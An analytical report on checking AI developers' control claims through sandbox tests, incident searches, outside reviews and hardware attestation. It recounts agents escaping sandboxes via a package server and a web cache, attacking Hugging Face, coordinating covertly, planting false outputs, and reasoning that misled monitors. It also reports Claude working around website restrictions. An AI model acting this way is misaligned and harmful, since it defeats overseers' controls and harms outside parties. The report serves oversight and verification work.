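| Only hosts listed by exact name | Contact a listed host, then an unlisted subdomain of it | The first attempt works and the second fails |
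| Programs may read from listed hosts but not upload to them | Send a file to a listed test server | The proxy refuses |
| No access to the cloud provider's credentials service | Request its fixed address, 169.254.169.254 | The attempt fails |
| No connection between the sandboxes of different runs | Start two runs and try to connect them | The attempt fails |

In the second test, the connection to the listed host has to succeed, because a broken testing tool would make every host look blocked. METR's documentation describes some ways such tests can mislead. In one configuration, programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as a Java client, can't reach a permitted host that the common download tool curl can reach. In another, a scan shows every port as open because the proxy accepts a connection before trying the destination. When the proxy is in use, the list where a developer would first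 look for permitted hosts is empty, and the real list is in a separate policy.

A tester should try to fetch a forbidden address directly and also through every service that the sandbox can reach. OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have passed a test of direct connections alone while agents were getting out through the package server. The tester should also try sending write requests through services meant for reading. On 26 May, agents at OpenAI sent write requests through a cache meant to supply web content and used it to set up their own relay on Hugging Face.

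METR acknowledges that blocking uploads doesn't stop an agent from hiding data in the web addresses it requests, so a developer could accurately say "agents cannot upload files to permitted hosts" but not "no data can leave." METR also notes that several of the guarantees apply only to Hawk's standard sandbox type. Hawk doesn't yet test for escapes or check the settings automatically before a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR tells users to inspect the final settings themselves before a sensitive run. An automatic test before every run, and again after any change, would be safer than relying on users to remember.

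### Searching for evidence against the sentence

Tests show how a control behaves now, while incident records may show how it behaved during the period a statement covers. Before OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, a search of its alert records for "ExploitGym" should have turned up the alert of 27 June.

Searching by system is better than searching by project. The earliest warnings about OpenAI's package server came from ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent tried to break into the server because its spreadsheet task relied on Google Drive links it couldn't open. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A search limited to cybersecurity evaluations would have missed both, though those evaluations used the same server. The owner should also ask the staff who run the system, because a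 colleague's observation, such as the one at OpenAI in late May, may never have led to an alert.

Developers increasingly use models to search transcripts, and a model can be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the monitors that review reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, the most serious of the three, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Network logs are a useful second source because they record a connection to a public address in the same way regardless of the model's reasoning.

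The owner should record which transcripts and dates the search covered, and test the search on known incidents to see how many it finds. If it misses two out of ten, "we found no other incidents" is much weaker evidence than it sounds, and the published version should include the miss rate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they changed

Both companies described repairs in late August, and these descriptions are also control statements. OpenAI lists its repairs under headings that read "Changes made", but many of the items are unfinished, so anyone who copied only the headings would record several controls that did not yet exist. For example, OpenAI "is developing" automated security tests, and its new protocol for misalignment incidents "will" set out who has to respond.

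| Repair | Status in the developer's own account | Who outside the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate network controls | In place | A tester with access to a sandbox and its settings |
| OpenAI is restricting or replacing shared services that could relay traffic | Under way | The same tester, once OpenAI gives a completion date |
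| OpenAI monitors reasoning in training and evaluations of its frontier models | In place, with coverage of all tool-using work and alerts within 30 minutes as goals | An evaluator who sets off a test alert and times the response |
| OpenAI can halt evaluations across the company by type | In development | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic moved high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes | Done | A tester with access to them |
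| Anthropic's outside testers verify sandbox settings before each evaluation | A condition of testing pre-release models with reduced safeguards | The testers themselves |

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider could check this by watching OpenAI replay the July transcripts through the monitor. Catching a known incident is weaker evidence than catching a new one, because engineers often adjust a monitor with the known incident in mind. Anthropic's account of its own replays is more informative because it includes a failure.

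Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some paused until people could review them. It also now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in a prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change helps because an instruction can't become false when somebody misconfigures the network.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A website owner could disprove this by finding a later visit from one of those evaluations, but couldn't confirm it.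 Anthropic also promised to publish standalone reports on model behaviour more often, which anyone can check.

Outside reviewers have so far confirmed little about the repairs. METR and Redwood Research staff spent a total of six days at OpenAI, but Redwood says the investigation did not cover the company's planned repairs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic has granted METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). With that access, a reviewer could check many of the repairs against actual settings and logs.

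### Keeping counter-evidence with the claim

A developer that searches its records properly will often find evidence that weakens one of its claims. It can keep that evidence attached to the claim. Engineers have developed this practice for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as a drone or a medical device is safe enough to use. They call anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case a defeater.

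In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters, along with a one-page template. Each card records the affected claim, where the evidence came from, why it matters, what the engineers did about it, what risk remains and a status such as open or mitigated. In one example, the safety argument for a drone's aircraft-avoidance system assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. But in 15% of 100 test missions, the sensors disagreed and the drone switched between avoiding and ignoring obstacles, and the card for this problem remains open.

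OpenAI could have written a card like the following on 7 July, before it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The card is hypothetical, but people at the company already knew the facts in it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | Agents in cybersecurity evaluations cannot reach the internet |
| Counter-evidence | An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, and responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of the package server |
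| Scope | Every workload that can reach the server, including training |
| Response | Removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the known weak points |
| Remaining risk | Agents can still reach a package server and may find another flaw |
| Status | Open |
| Review again when | An agent contacts an outside address, or a more capable model starts testing |

Whoever approved the system card two days later would then have had good reason to question any statement about isolation, and perhaps to ask why the evaluations were running at all.

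Anthropic's August risk report does something similar on a larger scale. According to thezvi's summary, it has numbered subsections on the company's own errors, including exposing reasoning to graders, training directly on misaligned behaviour and, in one case, failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources. Such a list is most useful if each entry names the claim it weakens, so that someone who reads only the claim will still find the exception.

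Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two detailed cases and not yet studied how other people use them. They found that many defeaters in the literature are too vague to help, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor problems and leaves out the serious ones to make its argument look well tested. The approver can guard against this by checking that every serious entry in the incident log has a card, because reading the cards alone would not show that one is missing.

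## What outside reviewers can confirm, and on what terms

An approver who checks a system card against the incident log still works for the company, so outside readers have to take the approver's word. Outside reviewers can check only the parts of a control statement that their terms let them examine. "METR reviewed this" might mean that METR tested a model, read a confidential document or spent eleven weeks with internal data, and these support very different conclusions.

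### Four forms of review

The most familiar kind of outside review is a test of the model. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such tests can show whether a model cheats or tries to leave the permitted area, but they show very little about the developer's own sandboxes. On 26 June, the day METR published its summary for Sol, agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package server, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

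A tester can sometimes confirm that a control on a public product is on, by sending requests it should block. The result holds only for the kind of account the tester used. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for contractors' chats, and a tester with an ordinary account would not have discovered this.

A reviewer can also read the confidential version of a developer's report. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had mostly represented the evidence clearly. But two months later, METR (2026) wrote that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated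 answers to such questions.

This kind of reading works well for finding weak arguments and differences between what a company writes privately and what it publishes. But reviewers have only the developer's description of a control, so they can confirm at most that the company describes a design consistently. In its updated review of the same section, METR noted that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the report.

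A reviewer on site can inspect configuration records, network logs and transcripts, which can show whether a control was on during particular runs and whether anything got through. An audit combines all of this work and covers the company's procedures as well as its models.

| Form of review | Was the control designed? | Was it switched on? | Did it work throughout? | Would it stop a capable agent? |
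|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | No | Only on public products, on the day of the test | No | Partly, by showing what the model tries |
| Reading the unredacted report | As the developer describes it | No | No | No |
| Inspecting records on site | Yes | Yes, for runs with records | Yes, if the logs are complete and nobody altered them | No |
| Full audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the auditors attack the control |

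Filling in the last column requires someone to attack the control itself. METR has done this at two companies. In work published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In work published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

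### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

The proposal describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which the proposal treats as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and cover risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

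An assurance level measures how much the auditor relies on the company's honesty, not how much a control statement claims. An AAL-4 audit might prove that a sandbox had a strict egress policy throughout June without giving any reason to think the sandbox would hold against July's model.

Brundage and colleagues also set out terms that would keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, while the public might see a redacted version. The proposal calls for a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors.

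Some of the contributors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more reviews being done. But they are also asking for a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review so far began on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which also sets out the terms of the review in detail.

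The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days on the premises. The credits were for analysing OpenAI's data and couldn't be used to pay salaries. METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It runs on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

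#### Scope

The reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. So the main example of outside review in 2026 did not set out to check any control statement. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because the review and the report were published on the same day.

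OpenAI also set the period under review. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post with the same title as the full report, gives it as 7 to 13 July, but the full report gives it as 26 June to 13 July. The difference matters because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the formal period, but virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day. Checking whether this was the first time was also outside the review's scope.

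#### Late data

The original plan was for one two-day visit. During the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds the agents that attacked Hugging Face but can miss those that only used the message board, so it could misrepresent what the agents were doing as a group. The reviewers pointed out this gap in their second draft. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the board. Excluding duplicates, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

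The late data changed the investigators' account. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the activity. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the public record might well have been a confident report containing that mistake.

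The reviewers also tested whether the data was complete, as any reviewer who depends on the developer's files should. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, since even finding all 100 actions would only support a figure of about 97%. Many of the transcripts were missing small pieces, so the reviewers could read only a bit over 90% of the activity.

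Another weakness of the records is that the agents under investigation had access to them. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false command outputs that agents had planted as experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control of the server to delete messages fairly easily. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents altered the copy much, but they can't rule it out.

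#### No access to the main model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's research model, which the reviewers could not use. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would behave the same way with a clearer instruction or a solvable task.

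The three reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol because most transcripts were far too long for them to read. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the reviewers were using one of the models under investigation to examine the evidence. They found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it described, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. They noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident that they would have. I would put more weight on their counts and the passages they checked by hand than on their general impressions of how the agents behaved, and they seem to take a similar view.

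#### What they could confirm

The outside reviewers established that one control had failed. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The reviewers had read the messages. This evidence doesn't show which settings were in force, because they couldn't query OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to ask for each dataset.

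Wijk and colleagues also found a possible mismatch outside their seven questions. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI wrote that a judge model had confirmed that each successful ExploitGym attack used the intended flaw. But Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that OpenAI's configuration of ExploitGym did not run a model to check this. Both could be true if OpenAI applied the judge only to the runs behind its published scores, or added it afterwards. Otherwise, the card describes a check that did not take place. A brief clarification from OpenAI could resolve the question.

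Throughout their report, the reviewers use phrases such as "OpenAI stated" and "OpenAI attested" to separate what OpenAI told them from what they saw. Readers can search for these phrases to quickly find the claims that still rest on the company's word. They include OpenAI's account of how it selected the first transcripts and its statements that the research model was not meant for production and that the transcripts were unredacted (though the reviewers saw no sign of redaction).

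### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a description of what an independent investigation after a serious incident should involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have outsiders lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. Investigators would look for what drove the misbehaviour and trace it to the training that produced it.

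| What METR asked for | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
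| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR had also said that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI investigation did this well. But it barely examined the root cause. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed orders on the message board. The reviewers had no remit to investigate this.

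METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving sandbox escapes. If each developer investigates only its own incidents and decides which dates to cover, nobody will be well placed to see a common cause.

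### Whether a review can be independent if the developer can redact it

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. A reader could fairly object that the review isn't independent, since the company under investigation decides what the public reads. Readers also can't tell which deletions were harmless and which were convenient for OpenAI.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The investigators marked redactions in the text and worked out with OpenAI how to describe what was missing. At the top of the report they state that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If they had disagreed, they could have said so there. The investigators therefore judge whether the missing information matters, but they don't decide what is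 removed.

The redactions the investigators describe mostly look minor. The private version had over a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, the names of outside services, and some context on how the research model was trained and used. The missing context is a more serious loss because it bears on why the model behaved as it did.

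A redaction statement can't disclose how outside pressure affected a report's tone. The investigators say they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they add that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims.

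The footnote is candid, and I think we should believe it when reading the report. The report's facts are probably sound, but its praise, such as the statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", comes from people who disclosed that they had a reason to be kind.

Reviewers have worked under quite different terms in other cases.

| Review | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
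| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | Limited verbatim extracts and removed some details |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing, and suggested small changes |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

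Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but removed a great deal from the November review, where its rights were narrower. A veto is still more worrying than a right to redact, because the public would never learn of a review that a developer had blocked, while readers of a redacted review at least know that something is missing.

Anthropic announced new terms for outside reviewers in mid-October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that outsiders need deep access because publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that METR's six-person team has nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and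 that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

### METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its own research significantly faster but did not believe the work was going twice as fast. METR had also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain.

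*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public wording was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

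Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company leaned towards a lower figure, but it left out the company's uncertainty. A reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic knew it was below the line, when in private it thought it might be above. No outsider could have found this by comparing public documents, so it is a good example of what reviewers can learn from the unredacted version.

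METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published a much larger study the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money but accepted free use of the models.

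METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was based mainly on a combined benchmark score, which gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

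News reports were less precise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in its opening summary that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. As with any technical report, readers should check the review itself.

In the redaction statement of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing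 the confidential information.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Competitors would want details of what makes AI research go faster, and speeding them up could be dangerous in itself. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any strong evidence on this subject, including evidence that embarrassed the company. METR also writes that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. If the people who saw it couldn't agree on what it meant, everyone else has even more need to see it, but they have to rely on METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the main estimate as obviously right but regretted the redactions.

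Cotra (2026), one of the OpenAI investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a general problem. Cotra writes that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

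She is right about claims that a model is safe overall, but many statements about specific controls are easier to confirm. The developer's records show whether a sandbox could reach the internet on 8 July, or whether a grader received the chain of thought. A reviewer could publish those facts without helping a competitor much, so a developer has a weaker case for redacting them than Anthropic had in November.

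### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers depend on staff to explain what records don't show, such as how someone built a dataset or why a setting changed. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers and found these conversations helpful. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn raised doubts about how freely staff can speak with reviewers.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and said they concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's research on whether models can reshape their reasoning when observed. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers,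 denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives accounts from OpenAI and the researchers. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared or which policies they had broken. Korbak says he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the letter. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

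The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The two are partly compatible, since a researcher can have permission to talk to a reviewer and still share something he shouldn't have. A company with real secrets has to be able to enforce its rules. But if the rules were clear and the breach was serious, OpenAI could have described the breach in general terms, and it has chosen not to.

The effect on reviews doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, and doesn't know what he did wrong, will probably say less the next time a reviewer asks an awkward question. The reviewer might not notice, because six days of guarded answers could produce a report that looks much the same as one based on frank answers.

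OpenAI still gives outside reviewers some access. METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system two weeks after the letter, though it may have run them before the letter. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing, before a review starts, which subjects staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. It could also let reviewers choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without a manager present.

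### A checklist for judging a review

Most reviews give their terms on the first page or in the footnotes. If a review omits one of the answers below, it is safer to assume the less favourable answer.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| **Access:** what did the reviewers see, and who chose it? | They drew records from the developer's systems themselves, tested whether the records were complete and picked whom to interview | The developer selected the files, or supplied only its own report |
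| **Scope:** does the review cover the control in question? | It names the control, the runs and the dates | It excludes safeguards, or the dates leave out earlier warnings |
| **Payment:** what did the reviewers receive? | They took no money from the developer, and they disclose any free credits | They charged a fee or hope for more work, and say nothing about it |
| **Redaction:** what is missing, and does it matter? | The reviewers describe what the developer removed and say whether their conclusions depend on it | There is no redaction statement, or the key evidence is missing |
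| **Right to publish:** could the developer have stopped the review? | The reviewers had a written right to publish before they started | The developer had a veto, even if it didn't use it |

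## Evidence that does not depend on the developer's word

Even a reviewer with wide access mostly reads records that the developer's own systems produced. Outsiders could check some statements about infrastructure against stronger evidence, such as a processor's signed record of the software it ran.

### Rerunning published code

If a developer publishes its sandbox software and network settings, anyone can start a sandbox, request a forbidden address and see whether the connection fails. The result is good evidence about the design and can settle whether a feature exists.

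But as with ROCK, the published code may differ from the internal version and settings that the developer actually ran.

Reproducible builds help outsiders check what software a developer is running. Engineers set up the build so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. An outsider can then compile the code and calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If the developer's machine reports the same hash, it should be running the same software, provided the report is genuine.

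### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed record that a given piece of software ran in a given configuration. It requires a processor with a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
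2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes are the "measurement".
3. A verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value.

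The verifier can calculate the expected value by rebuilding the software, or get it from someone else who has rebuilt it. One honest person who rebuilds the published version and reports a mismatch can expose a developer who has substituted different software. Keeping the expected values where the developer can't quietly change them also helps. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a design that checks measurements against a third party's record.

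Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. This is usually an improvement, since Intel has little reason to help an AI company lie about its sandboxes. But the protection is weaker when the developer owns the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extracted secrets from enclaves. Both required physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers have also extracted key material from one generation of AMD processors using software alone.

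### An example with an egress policy

Suppose a developer writes, "On 8 July, our evaluation agents could connect only to one package server." The developer could support this claim with a system like the prototype described in *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026). The agent runs in one protected virtual machine, and the software that enforces its policy runs in another. The agent's machine has no direct network connection, so every request goes through the second machine. Even if the agent takes over its own machine, it can't change the policy.

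The policy in this example is a short file that permits the package server and refuses everything else. When the second machine loads the file, it logs the file's hash. The log begins with the machine's attestation, so a verifier can connect the policy to the software that enforced it.

| What the verifier checks | What a match establishes |
|---|---|
| The signature and the random number | A genuine protected machine produced a fresh report |
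| The software's hash against the public source code | The machine loaded enforcement software that anyone can inspect |
| The policy's hash against the published file | The machine loaded this policy |
| Later entries in the log | Nobody loaded a different policy before the run ended |

Even if all four checks succeeded, the agents could still reach the internet by exploiting the package server, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Abdollahi and colleagues say they trust the user to choose the right policy, and their guarantees don't cover misuse of services the policy permits. Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, but not whether the code is correct. Attestation would still have helped here, because a reviewer could have read the real policy, noticed the package server and asked how well it would withstand an attack.

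An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could attest 1,000 sandboxes and run 50 more without attestation. To support a statement about all its evaluations, the developer would need a list of every run with an attestation for each, and outsiders would need an independent way to check the list.

The measurement has to include the settings, too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement, so an insider could have used them to run malicious code while the attestation stayed valid. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed the severe ones before launch. Trail of Bits blamed the implementation rather than the basic idea, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. An egress policy that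 loads after the measurement, without a logged hash, would have the same weakness.

### Safety tests inside protected hardware

Attestation can also show that a particular model received a particular score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three benchmarks on a small Llama model inside an Amazon enclave, which signed a record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. In their design, a user can confirm that the model answering a question is the one that was tested. This would expose a developer that tested one version and released another, even by mistake.

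The prototype was expensive because its enclave could not use a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU. An unprotected processor of the same kind cost $2.61. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

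Google has since run tests on a protected GPU. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights (the numbers that define it), and that Google could not see their prompts. An earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

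The announcement claims that Google can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stayed private, but the technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. The evaluator, AVERI, knew and accepted that some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google quite a lot, even though they were testing its model.

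Other prototypes record what happens while a model is in use. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches to each response a proof that a named safety filter ran. If Anthropic's systems had produced such proofs, a simple check for missing ones could have revealed much sooner that its bioweapon classifiers were off for some traffic. But these proofs do not show how well the filter worked. One filter in the experiments caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety.

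*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a signed record of every action an agent attempts and whether a monitor allowed it. The monitor blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the agent's plan. To apply privacy law, it relied on another model's judgement, and it missed about 18% of violations by one of the three agents. The paper's summary that the monitor "prevents any deviation across all models and workloads" is therefore too strong. The signed record would accurately show that the monitor had allowed those violations.

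| Prototype | What the signed record can show | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Which policy was loaded and which connections the agent made | Tasks took 7% longer, and the log added another 4% |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Which model got which score | 2.2 times the price of an unprotected processor |
| Trask and colleagues | Which software handled the confidential model and test | Under 5% extra computing, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA post that the pilot did not measure |
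| Jin and colleagues | That a named filter ran before a response | 34% slower on average, on a server costing 18.5 times as much |
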